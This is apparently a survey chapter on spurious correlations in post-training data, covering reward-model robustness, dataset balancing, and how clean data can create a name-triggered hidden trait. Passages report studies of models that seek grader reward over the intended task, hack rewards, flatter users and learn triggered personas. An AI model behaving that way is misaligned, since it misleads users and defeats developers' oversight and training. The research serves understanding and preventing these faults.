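*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses core edits to train reward models, in a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that matter for an answer, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites the answer to make it better or worse on one of them. The original and the rewrite form a preference pair.

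A clearer answer may also be longer, in which case the reward model learns from the pair to prefer length as well as clarity. To counter this, Crome attaches the same two answers to an unrelated question, where both are useless, and trains the reward model to score them equally. It does the same with pairs from the original data, and calls all of these tied pairs neutral pairs.

The table gives accuracy for a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. RewardBench is a general test made up of comparisons between responses, and reWordBench repeats such comparisons after changes that should not matter, such as paraphrases and added irrelevant text. The training data comes from UltraFeedback.

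| Training | UltraFeedback (held-out pairs) | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM (borrowed responses) | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome looks slightly harmful on held-out pairs from the training source, so a developer who tested only on those pairs would have rejected it. Its advantage also depends on the model. With Qwen2.5 7B, it beat RRM on RewardBench by only 1.1 percentage points.

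Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the edits, and some of the gain may come from its knowledge. When Srivastava and colleagues used a weaker editor, Gemma 3 27B, accuracy was 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench, still above RRM on both. The neutral pairs also helped, since core edits alone did worse than every version that included some kind of tie. One version made its ties by paraphrasing an answer, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, and then the pair is no longer a tie.

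### Borrowing responses from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gets a similar kind of balance without rewriting. It adds the chosen and rejected responses from two other prompts, picked at random, to each prompt's own pair. It labels each of the prompt's own responses as better than each of the four borrowed ones, which makes eight new pairs. It labels any two borrowed responses as a tie, which makes six more.

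In the eight new pairs with a winner, originally chosen and originally rejected responses win equally often and lose equally often. A feature that was more common among chosen responses therefore becomes about as common among losers as among winners. If the longer response wins 60% of the original pairs, it wins about half of the new ones, and only 51% of the original and new pairs combined. Liu and colleagues then filtered the new pairs, mainly to remove those that were too easy.

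In their own experiments, also on Gemma 2 9B, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from the hard chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Models trained by DPO on the new reward model's labels wrote shorter responses, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. Their win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length, was 52.5% instead of 33.5%.

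But the reward model can solve the eight new pairs from the topic alone. When both responses address the prompt, the longer one still wins 60% of the time. A model could learn to ignore length when one response is off topic but keep using it when both are on topic, which is the case that matters in use. Crome's neutral pairs have the same weakness. Responses became shorter after RRM, which suggests that the training also reduces reliance on length between on-topic responses to some extent, though neither study isolates how much.

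### When every edit counts against the feature

Editing spurious features is a more direct way to counter a known bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models on pairs of responses that differed mainly in length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, with 100 pairs for each feature. It measured skew, the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the response with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the model's choice differs from the majority human choice.

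For training, they took preference pairs in which neither response had the feature and told GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. Between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs per feature were enough to change the reward models' behaviour. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
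| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. But the improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. For sycophancy and structure, the reward models may have moved further from human judgement.

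Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute those two increases to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the reward models chose sycophantic responses less often than people did, and structured responses about as often as people did. Every new pair penalised the feature, so training lowered both rates anyway. The theory of ties predicts this risk for any pairs aimed at one feature. A builder could avoid it by measuring the bias first and adding pairs only where the model chooses responses with the feature more often than people do.

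### The editor's marks

In those training pairs, GPT-4o rewrote every rejected response and none of the chosen ones. Any other change it makes when rewriting, such as correcting spelling or smoothing the rhythm, therefore also predicts rejection. The tests could not detect this new confound because GPT-4o had rewritten both responses in every test pair.

Edited text can be easy to detect. In Kaushik and colleagues' data, BERT could tell original film reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time, even though many different people had made the revisions. On the shorter sentence pairs, it did little better than always guessing the more common kind. A single language model may edit more consistently than a group of people. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that language models asked to correct only the grammar of human essays still changed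 the meaning significantly. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Actor*, built a detector that looks for separate traces of a text's creator and editor, to distinguish human writing polished by a language model from machine writing disguised as human.

Marks left by editing can undermine a dataset even when edited text is equally common with both behaviours. Suppose we add a core edit of each prompt to the confounded thousand. Across the whole set, neither wording nor the presence of marks now predicts the behaviour better than chance. But wording still predicts it in 90% of the originals, and the opposite rule works for 90% of the edits. A model that recognised every edited prompt could follow the wording in the originals, reverse the rule in the edits, and be right on 1,800 of the 2,000 prompts without reading the request. If it told edits from originals correctly only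 77.3% of the time, regardless of their content, it would still be right on about 72%. Kaushik and colleagues raise the same worry about their own data, but their models' gains on Amazon reviews and tweets suggest that the models did not mainly learn this shortcut.

### Rewriting the rewrite

The remedy is to compare edited text only with edited text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed it to measure how strongly a reward model responds to a feature. Let R(y) be the reward for response y, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y with the feature set to w, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. For a response that has the feature, the obvious estimate of its effect is

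R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)),

but this includes the effect of everything else the editor changed. RATE has the editor restore the feature in a second rewrite and uses that in place of the original:

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

Reber and colleagues give the example of a film review that begins with a vowel and is full of typing errors. A reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the errors without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite began with a vowel again, still had no errors, and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points, whereas comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. As Reber and colleagues added more errors to the reviews that began with a vowel, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the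 estimate from RATE, which uses double rewrites, stayed close to it.

The editor's incidental changes cancel if they follow the same distribution in both directions and their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the feature. They then contribute the same average amount to both terms. These conditions may not be necessary. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

The correction made a large difference for real reward models. RATE estimated a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses did, so some reports of length bias may partly reflect other differences between those responses. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses the same idea to test a new reward model, comparing a rewritten response with a shortened rewrite of it.

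RATE measures reward models rather than training them, but the same principle applies to training data. In the confounded thousand, the builder could leave 50 prompts in each cell unedited and put the other 400 formal requests for code and 400 plain requests for prose through the editor twice, first to change the wording and then to change it back. The first rewrites would go into the two small cells, and the second rewrites would replace the originals in the two large ones. Every cell would then hold 50 unedited prompts and 400 edited ones, so a rule that combined wording with the presence of editing marks would be right only half the time. The design fails if the model can tell one round of editing from two. No published experiment appears to have tried this design.

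*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) handles the marks an editor leaves on rewritten examples inside the reward model. It learns which patterns in the model's activations correspond to features such as length and confidence, and uses a separate term for changes that all rewrites share, so that the editor's habits aren't counted as part of any named feature.

### What an edit cannot hold fixed

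Rewriting can fill a cell that has no natural examples, which selection cannot do. It also produces pairs that differ in almost nothing but one feature, whereas two natural examples usually differ in many ways. But where natural examples exist, they may work better. *BiasReducer* compares the two approaches on five reward models. Training with RRM's borrowed responses improved accuracy on a test of superficial biases by an average of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for training on rewritten pairs. Rewriting did better for one of the five models (7.1 points against 4.4). Both were baselines for the paper's own method, so either approach might be capable of better results.

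Some edits cannot change one feature alone. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make responses longer and change nothing else. In their example, the longer version of a short sentence on the benefits of exercise adds jogging, cycling, a daily half-hour and the hormone cortisol, so it contains more information and jargon as well as more words. Their edits for vagueness also change the content. One instruction was to cover a wider range of topics in little detail, and the reverse was to cover a single topic in more depth. The pairs still test a real preference, but a builder cannot vary vagueness while keeping the substance the same.

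Automatic checks catch the cruder failures. *DynaCF* (2026) rejects an edited response if it shares too few words with the original or, in some subjects, if any number has changed. It shortens a chosen response only when it is much longer than the rejected one. If no edit passes, it leaves the example unchanged. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses two judge models to score edits from 1 to 10, with high scores for edits that change the target feature and little else. But a judge model may miss the same side effects that the editor missed.

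Other features are hard to separate by editing because they depend on the model's earlier training. Changing "Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod" to name James Watt makes the claim false, but also replaces a common statement with one that was rare or absent in the earlier training data. If every false claim in a dataset came from such edits, the model could learn to reject unfamiliar claims, including true ones about obscure inventors. Dataset builders can separate falsity from unfamiliarity by also selecting obscure truths and popular misconceptions, which such edits cannot supply.

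## How balanced data can still teach the wrong rule

Balancing a dataset removes the advantage of particular rules, such as giving code whenever the prompt is formal, but other rules may still fit every example. Some researchers therefore doubt that balancing is a good general remedy. Recent experiments also show that adding harmless, well-matched data can give a model a fault it did not have before.

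### Balancing every word

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, make the broadest case against the practice. They start from a 2021 paper by Matt Gardner and colleagues on what it calls competency problems. Gardner and colleagues assumed that every correlation between a single word and the right label is spurious, because some context can always reverse what the word suggests. "Amazing" usually marks a positive review, but it does not after "not" or in a sarcastic one. A dataset meets their standard if, for every word x and every label y,

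p(y | x) = 1/|Y|,

where |Y| is the number of labels. With two labels, each word occurs equally often with each.

For the dataset of code and prose, this standard would apply to far more than formal wording. The word "function", for example, would have to occur as often in requests for prose ("explain the function of the kidneys") as in requests for code.

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that even balancing each word across the labels is not enough. In their example, a training set has two positive reviews, "very good" and "not bad", and two negative ones, "very bad" and "not good". The set is balanced because each of the four words appears once in a positive review and once in a negative one. A model could fit it by learning what the words mean, but it could also memorise the four phrases. It would then call "not very good" positive, because that contains "very good", and it could only guess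 at "good" on its own.

The next step would be to balance pairs of words too, but Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing can go too far. Their example is the XOR function, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input alone predicts the output, but the two together determine it. Balancing the pairs would mean adding a copy of each case with the opposite output, which would leave nothing to learn. Similarly, if the longest document in a text dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words leaves no relation between documents and labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the shortcuts and keep the signal.

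They also doubt that anyone should want such a dataset. The question "Who is the president of the U.S.?" doesn't specify a year or whether it concerns a television series, so a reader assumes the present and the real world. Similarly, a reader can assume that someone who receives a gift is happy, which is usually but not always true. A model that had unlearned every association of this kind would lack sensible defaults when the context is incomplete. They make an exception for social biases, such as a link between gender and occupation, because those defaults do harm.

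The argument about lost signal does not apply when a builder balances only named nuisance variables. Both inputs of the XOR function are core features, and balancing the pair means giving the same input two contradictory answers. Crossing tone, format and language never produces such contradictions. Let C be the core content of a prompt, N all the nuisance variables together and B the right behaviour. Crossing makes P(B | N) equal to P(B), but the content still determines the behaviour, so P(B | C, N) is 0 or 1 for every prompt, however many nuisance variables the builder adds. Contradictory labels are acceptable only when two behaviours are equally good.

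Counterbalancing also leaves useful defaults intact unless the builder includes them among the features to balance. For example, crossing a user's opinion with the truth of a claim teaches the model nothing about who is president. The risk is limited to clues that help the model interpret unclear prompts, such as vocabulary that shows how much a user knows.

The claim that balancing too little leaves shortcuts does apply to post-training data, because any list of nuisance variables omits something. Wei and colleagues crossed opinion with truth, but every false claim in their data still contained "is not". Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve generalisation, but they conclude that it cannot remove all of them, and they seem to be right about that.

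Schwartz and Stanovsky's historical evidence is weaker. Between 2018 and 2020, several teams built tests by filtering out examples that were easy for an existing model, and larger models soon solved what was left. Scores rose from 59% to 86% on SWAG and from 47% to 93% on HellaSWAG. Schwartz and Stanovsky take this to mean that larger models learn subtler correlations. But better understanding of language would also have raised the scores, so we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

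One of their proposed alternatives suits post-training well. They gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", and it predicted positive with 99.99% confidence, although the sentence does not say whether the surprise was pleasant. Such a classifier has to choose a label, but an assistant can ask, so a builder can add prompts that do not make clear which behaviour is wanted, with a short clarifying question as the target response.

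### Contrast that creates a trigger

People usually fix a confound by adding examples of a missing kind, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding only one of the missing kinds can create a confound.

In their main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its replies contained numbers but no German. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these replies. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from another copy of itself through unrelated data like this, but here the trained model never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. The model trained on this mixture answered general questions in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned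 Michael, and never when it did not.

The longer training does not explain the change. Training on the 5,000 replies alone for as many steps gave no German, and training on 100,000 such replies gave at most 4.0%. When the researchers deleted all the names, the rate was zero in each of nine settings, including some where it had been above 90%.

The effect also occurs without hidden signals in numbers. In another experiment, 600 examples contained requests for a bird name on Michael's behalf, answered with names from an 1838 book that are no longer used. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B answered 8.1% of general questions from Michael in a 19th-century manner. Adding 20,000 examples in which James or Alice received bird names still in use raised this to 71.9%. However, the judge model was lenient. In a manual check of 220 answers that it had counted as 19th-century, from a model other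 than Qwen3-8B, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century persona.

The result is less strange when the data are laid out in a two-by-two table, with the name present or absent and the trait present or absent. The original data fill only the cell with both the name and the trait. Because the name never varies, these data cannot show whether it matters. The added data fill only the cell with neither. In the combined data, the name predicts the trait perfectly, so the two are confounded.

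Clarke and colleagues explain why the model does not blame the name from the start with ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum while penalising large weights. Let b_task be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task of continuing numbers, and b_name the part it attributes to the name. With n_p examples that have the trait and n_c clean ones, and the full trait set to 1, the fit minimises

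n_p(1 − b_task − b_name)² + q n_c b_task² + a b_task² + c b_name².

Here q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task matches the original one, while a and c are the penalties. The name is a small part of the prompt, so it needs a large weight to have much influence, and c is much bigger than a. Without clean data, the cheapest fit attributes nearly everything to the task. Ordinary conversation doesn't contain that task, so the trait does not appear there. Clean data show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The share attributed to the name is

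L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)).

The next table uses the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with q = 1. The first two rows apply the formula, and the other two extend the same regression to designs that Clarke and colleagues did not consider.

| Design | Michael, trait | Michael, no trait | Others, trait | Others, no trait | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
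| Clean data added | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| Clean data for Michael added too | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 0.43 |
| Names shuffled over all examples | 238 | 4,762 | 4,762 | 95,238 | 0.00 |

(L is not a rate of German replies, so its closeness to 72% in the second row is a coincidence.)

A crossed design would fill the two empty cells with examples of Michael without the trait and of other people with it. Adding only the first kind weakens the trigger but does not remove it, because half of Michael's examples still have the trait and nobody else's do. Shuffling the names makes the trait equally common with and without Michael, so the name gets no weight.

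Clarke and colleagues did not test whether clean examples containing the trigger would help, since they used none, but their theory implies that they would. The penalty c has the same effect as c extra examples that contain the name without the task or the trait, so real examples of that kind would act like a larger penalty. The closest experiment deleted the names, which also stops them from predicting the trait, and this eliminated the effect. The researchers suggest removing or standardising features that reveal where an example came from, but they have not tried this on a realistic dataset.

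Measurements of the model's activations fit the regression account. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training moved the activations in the direction that an instruction to speak German produces. Training on the original data alone moved them slightly, by 100 units for prompts with Michael and 51 for prompts with other names. Training on the mixture moved them by 600 units for Michael, while the movement for other names was almost at right angles to that direction. But the account is incomplete, because it predicts that the original data alone will never teach the trait. Gemma 3 4B learned it from about 50,000 examples without any clean data, and with 200,000 it always answered Michael in German.

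Closely matched clean data had the strongest effect. Each training set had 5,000 examples, 4% of them with archaic bird names. The persona appeared in 77.5% of Qwen's answers to Michael when the clean answers were modern names for the same species, and in 39.8% when they were other names from the book that are still in use. Clean data made of general instructions had almost no effect. In the refusal experiments of Xue and colleagues, matching helped a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but it sharpens any distinction in the data, including an accidental one. A builder who adds matched examples should therefore check what else separates them from the originals, such as a name, a template or the model that wrote them.

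The same thing can happen to inoculation prompts. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of a model exploiting a grading rule, each with a system prompt that asked for the exploit. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the trained model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When they replaced 80% of the examples with normal answers under an ordinary system prompt, misalignment rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary one. Every run had the same number of training steps. A developer who tested the 970 examples by training on them alone would have found little wrong with them. Checking OLMo 3's preference pairs one at a time would have been similarly misleading, because single examples did not reveal the teachers' traits.

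### Memorised exceptions

A dataset with all its cells filled can still fail if the model memorises examples. Twenty features with two levels each have 1,048,576 combinations, so nearly every one of 1,000 prompts would have a unique combination. A lookup table of these combinations could then give the right behaviour for every prompt without using the content. A rule that combines features can also be much simpler than a lookup table, as in the half-fraction.

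A model trained on balanced data can still learn a shortcut if it memorises the few examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues studied this in image classifiers in 2020. In one of their datasets, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of the land birds against land. They gave the rare combinations extra weight in training, which made the background and the type of bird independent in the weighted data. Once networks were large enough to fit every training image, making them even larger tended to raise their error on the rare combinations. Discarding common images until the groups were equal in size worked better for these networks. They suggested that a large network can use the background for most images and memorise the exceptions, if that takes less memorising than learning to recognise the birds.

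The thousand prompts show why copies and new examples differ. Suppose a model can work out the right behaviour from the content in 85% of prompts and would have to memorise the other 15%. It could instead follow the wording and memorise every exception.

| Dataset | Different prompts | To memorise with the wording rule | To memorise with the content rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded (450 and 50) | 1,000 | 100 | 150 |
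| Small cells copied until all have 450 | 1,000 | 100 | 150 |
| Large cells cut to 50 | 200 | 100 | 30 |
| 250 different prompts in every cell | 1,000 | 500 | 150 |

The second dataset is perfectly counterbalanced by count, but a model still has to memorise less to follow the wording rule than the content rule. Builders who fill a small cell with copies, or with light paraphrases of a few prompts, may therefore gain less than they would expect from the totals. Cutting the large cells works in this example but removes 800 prompts, and writing new prompts puts the wording rule at the greatest disadvantage.

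This count is only a rough guide to what a language model will do. Post-training often makes just a few passes through the data, which limits memorising, and a pretrained model may already handle the content of most prompts easily. Evidence on model size is also mixed. In Shaib and colleagues' template experiment, the largest model lost the most accuracy in borrowed templates, but the smallest version of Tülu 3 learned its accidental correlations most consistently.

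A cell can also have too few examples to teach anything. With 100,000 clean lists, Clarke and colleagues found that 500 examples with the trait led to German replies 18% of the time at the end of training, while 400 had no effect. The threshold seemed to depend on batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update. With 500 trait examples, no run learned the trait in batches of 64 or fewer, but all three runs learned it at least weakly in batches of 256, which on average contained at least one of those examples. Tülu 3 learned who had made it from fewer than 250 prompts among about 940,000, so an openly stated lesson may need far fewer examples than a hidden one. A builder who adds a few corrective examples to a large dataset should test whether they had an effect.

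Testing a model on new prompts from combinations seen in training can reveal whether it has memorised individual examples, but a model that has memorised the combinations will still pass. To detect that, the builder can leave a combination out of training, such as polite French prompts that ask for a list, and then test the model on it with both behaviours.

### Strategies that pay in every task

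*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how a trait can spread in reinforcement learning without earning any reward itself. It uses the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists developed to relate changes in a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. In its simplest form, for a small training step of size η,

change in how common the trait is ≈ η Cov(trait, reward).

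The paper illustrates this with a toy policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions. Training used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several responses to a prompt relative to one another. Reward depended only on an action's quality, but a separate trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that no action displayed could not become more common.

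Varying the tasks changes how strongly each habit covaries with success on average. Suppose that each kind of task has its own shortcut, which raises the success rate by 20 percentage points in that kind and has no effect elsewhere. A general strategy of working out what the grader checks raises success by only 5 points, but in every kind. If there are k equally common kinds of task, a given shortcut raises average success by 20/k points and the general strategy raises it by 5. With one kind of task, the shortcut's effect is four times as large as the general strategy's. With ten kinds, the shortcut adds only 2 points on average, so the general strategy spreads faster if both habits are equally common at the start.

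Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures. The paper predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One of these is reward-seeking, in which a model pursues whatever its grader rewards and does the intended task only as a means to that.

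*Physics of RL* proposes the same hypothesis based on a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare before training. The variety needed, plotted against the initial rate of reward-seeking, is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in that rate multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. A reader's comment on *Physics of RL* points out that what a model learns about seeking reward in one environment has to transfer to the others. If the model had to learn the habit afresh for each kind of task, variety would give the habit no advantage.

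Experiments on real models have so far given different answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this with versions of OLMo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both experiments compared less training with more, so neither shows what variety contributes.

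Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training might favour about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. The covariance argument also applies to good habits, such as checking one's work and reading the request carefully. These are rewarded in most tasks, so variety should help them spread too.

Crossing can deal with only part of this problem. A builder can separate the intended task from a visible sign of reward, as with the programming tasks whose tests miss the bug. But no training task can penalise a model for successfully pursuing the reward itself. A reward-seeking model looks the same as a model with the intended goal when the scorer is accurate, because both do the task, and it earns more reward than that model when the scorer is wrong. The builder could try tasks whose prompts describe the grader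 falsely, so that acting on the description lowers the reward. This might teach a model to ignore such descriptions, or to look for better evidence of what the grader rewards.

### Agreement without correct answers

Varied prompts can also reinforce a fault when the model generates the answers it is trained on. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers across related prompts or repeated attempts, usually without anyone supplying the right answer. In one version, the model answers a plain prompt, then learns to give the same answer when a biasing cue, such as the user's opinion, is added. This resembles the spurious edits in the previous section, except that nobody has checked the answer.

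Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on 108 models that they had deliberately trained to have one of four faults. Sycophancy got worse in most runs, and only 12% to 42% of runs reduced it, depending on the method. Emergent misalignment usually declined, as did reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The two most effective methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs.

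Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that are stable from one prompt to the next and weakens brittle ones. For methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, they prove that selection makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and rarer if they are less likely to. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are sycophantic and the method keeps the best of three. If sycophantic answers always score higher, the kept answer is sycophantic whenever at least one of the three is, which happens 1 − 0.4³, or 94%, of the time. If they always score lower, the kept answer is sycophantic only when all three are, which happens 0.6³, or 22%, of the time. In the experiments, selection contributed to the rise in sycophancy, but much of the decline in the brittle faults also occurred when the models trained on their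 own answers without selection.

In every example used to train the sycophantic models, a user proposed a correct greatest common divisor for two numbers and the model confirmed it. The cell for users who propose wrong answers was empty, and the trained models confirmed wrong answers too. Making a model's answers more consistent with each other cannot fill that cell, because a model can confirm wrong answers consistently.

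The fourth fault was an ordinary spurious correlation. Restaurant reviews that mentioned "ambiance" tended to have scores of 3 or 4 in training, and the test reversed this link. Consistency training had almost no overall effect on this fault, because it gives the model no evidence that the link is false, whereas a balanced set would include correctly scored reviews that break the link.

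## What balancing costs and how it compares with other remedies

Balancing a dataset takes work to find the confound, produce the missing examples, and check the result. It also means losing surplus examples. Producing the missing examples is now often the smallest of these burdens.

### A budget for one behaviour

Suppose a dataset has 8,000 prompts, half of which call for code. Of the code prompts, 90% are formal, 90% come with a system prompt, and 90% open the conversation. For the other prompts, each figure is 10%. Within each half, the three features occur independently. They combine to make eight kinds of prompt, and splitting each kind by whether it calls for code gives 16 cells.

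| Features typical of code prompts | Kinds of prompt | Code examples in each | Prose examples in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 2,916 | 4 |
| Two | 3 | 324 | 36 |
| One | 3 | 36 | 324 |
| None | 1 | 4 | 2,916 |

Each of the three features alone predicts the behaviour 90% of the time, and the majority of the three predicts it 97.2% of the time. A builder who can only select from these prompts has to keep equal numbers of the two behaviours within each combination of features, which leaves 448 of the 8,000 prompts.

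Rewriting prompts avoids that loss. A program can add or remove a standard system prompt or an unrelated earlier exchange, so only the wording needs an editor. If the editor makes 1,600 code prompts plain and 1,600 prose prompts formal, the builder can assign the other two factors so that every cell has 500 prompts. A language model would make these 3,200 edits for about $4, at the price of the film-review rewrites described earlier (about $60 for 50,000). Crowd workers paid 65 cents a revision would cost $2,080 and take about 267 hours. Sending another 3,200 prompts through the model twice, so that traces of editing don't predict the behaviour, would raise the cost of using the model to about $12.

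Checking takes more work. When Doan and colleagues restyled conversations, about one turn in four did not keep the exact request. A person who spent a minute on each of the 6,400 edited prompts would need 107 hours. The trained model must also be tested, which takes 800 new prompts at 50 per cell. Because the test is crossed, every prompt helps measure all three factors, with 400 prompts at each level. If the model's error rate is near 10%, chance alone would produce a gap between levels of less than 4.2 percentage points about 95% of the time.

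Finding the confound can take the most computation. A typical set of 15 SURF searches uses between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts for one behaviour in one model.

### Predicting bad habits from the data

An audit can also start from the data, before any training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried this on Dolci, the collection that includes OLMo 3's preference pairs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, which often match recognisable concepts. They grouped features that tend to occur together, and separately grouped pairs whose responses cover similar matter. For each combination of the two, they calculated

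Δ = (mean of u inside the group of pairs) − (mean of u outside it),

where u measures how much more often the features appear in the chosen response than in the rejected one. Subtracting the outside mean removes differences that run through the whole dataset, such as longer chosen responses. It could also hide a habit that the labels favour equally everywhere.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci with DPO and compared the predictions with the actual changes in its responses to Dolci prompts. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation (R² = 0.9). Predictions from a similar search that started from kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), partly because many of those kinds each made up only about 0.1% of the data. The audit found pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests, and the trained model refused fewer such requests. It also found pairs that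 reward flattering replies to speculative physics and pairs that reward invented links in replies on sensitive topics.

A clean audit does not prove that a dataset is safe. Bhalla and colleagues found few clearly sycophantic responses outside physics, and DPO barely changed Llama's scores on general sycophancy tests. But Blank and colleagues found that DPO on these pairs made OLMo 3 much more sycophantic. The models and tests differ, so both results may be right, but a builder needs to test the trained model's behaviour as well as inspect the data.

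### How many counterexamples are enough

The number of counterexamples needed depends partly on how easily a model learns the spurious feature. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to sort passages into two classes, one of Spanish code and the other of English prose. When they tested it on English code and Spanish prose, it sorted the passages by language, regardless of whether they were code.

They repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and found that they could give each feature a single strength score, like a chess rating. The difference between two scores correctly predicted which feature the model would follow in 92.4% of the pairs left out of the calculation. Language and odd spellings were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. This is a problem for safety training, where the feature the model is meant to learn is often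 the weaker one.

In the same experiments, the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data. Adding one whole missing cell, such as English code labelled as code, was enough for the model to handle the remaining cell in 69% of pairs. This usually failed when the shortcut was stronger by more than about 12.7 units of log-odds (odds of about 330,000 to 1). Most of those failures involved safety behaviours such as lying. AI ran most of these experiments. The person who wrote them up thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

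Other studies found that the share does matter. In the maze games of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents needed 1% to 10% of levels to separate the two goals. In the log-odds formula of Matton and colleagues, a spurious feature multiplies the odds by 19 when 5% of examples contradict it, and by 3 when 25% do.

These results may be compatible. If a model can detect the intended feature with near certainty, a factor of 19 rarely changes its answer, and it only needs enough counterexamples to teach it to use that feature. If the intended feature is hard to detect, the model will keep using the shortcut in proportion to how well the shortcut predicts. A builder can find the number needed for a given case by training on increasing amounts, such as 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 counterexamples, and stopping where accuracy on a reversed test levels off.

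### Whether the training method matters

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared SFT, DPO and KTO, which learns from responses marked good or bad. They used each method to train three Llama models on nine datasets, with a spurious pattern in 10% or 90% of the examples, for 162 trained models in total. In some datasets, correct answers always contained a needless word or date and incorrect ones never did. In others, correct answers came from an unusually narrow range, such as the numbers 1 to 5.

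The increase from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy, but not always. In arithmetic, DPO and KTO scored higher than SFT at both levels, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. In questions about a document, SFT typically scored 40% to 48% and DPO and KTO scored 30% to 34%, although Shuieh and colleagues also report that SFT's accuracy fell more sharply on these questions. Accuracy was very low on two of the three instruction-following tasks with all three methods.

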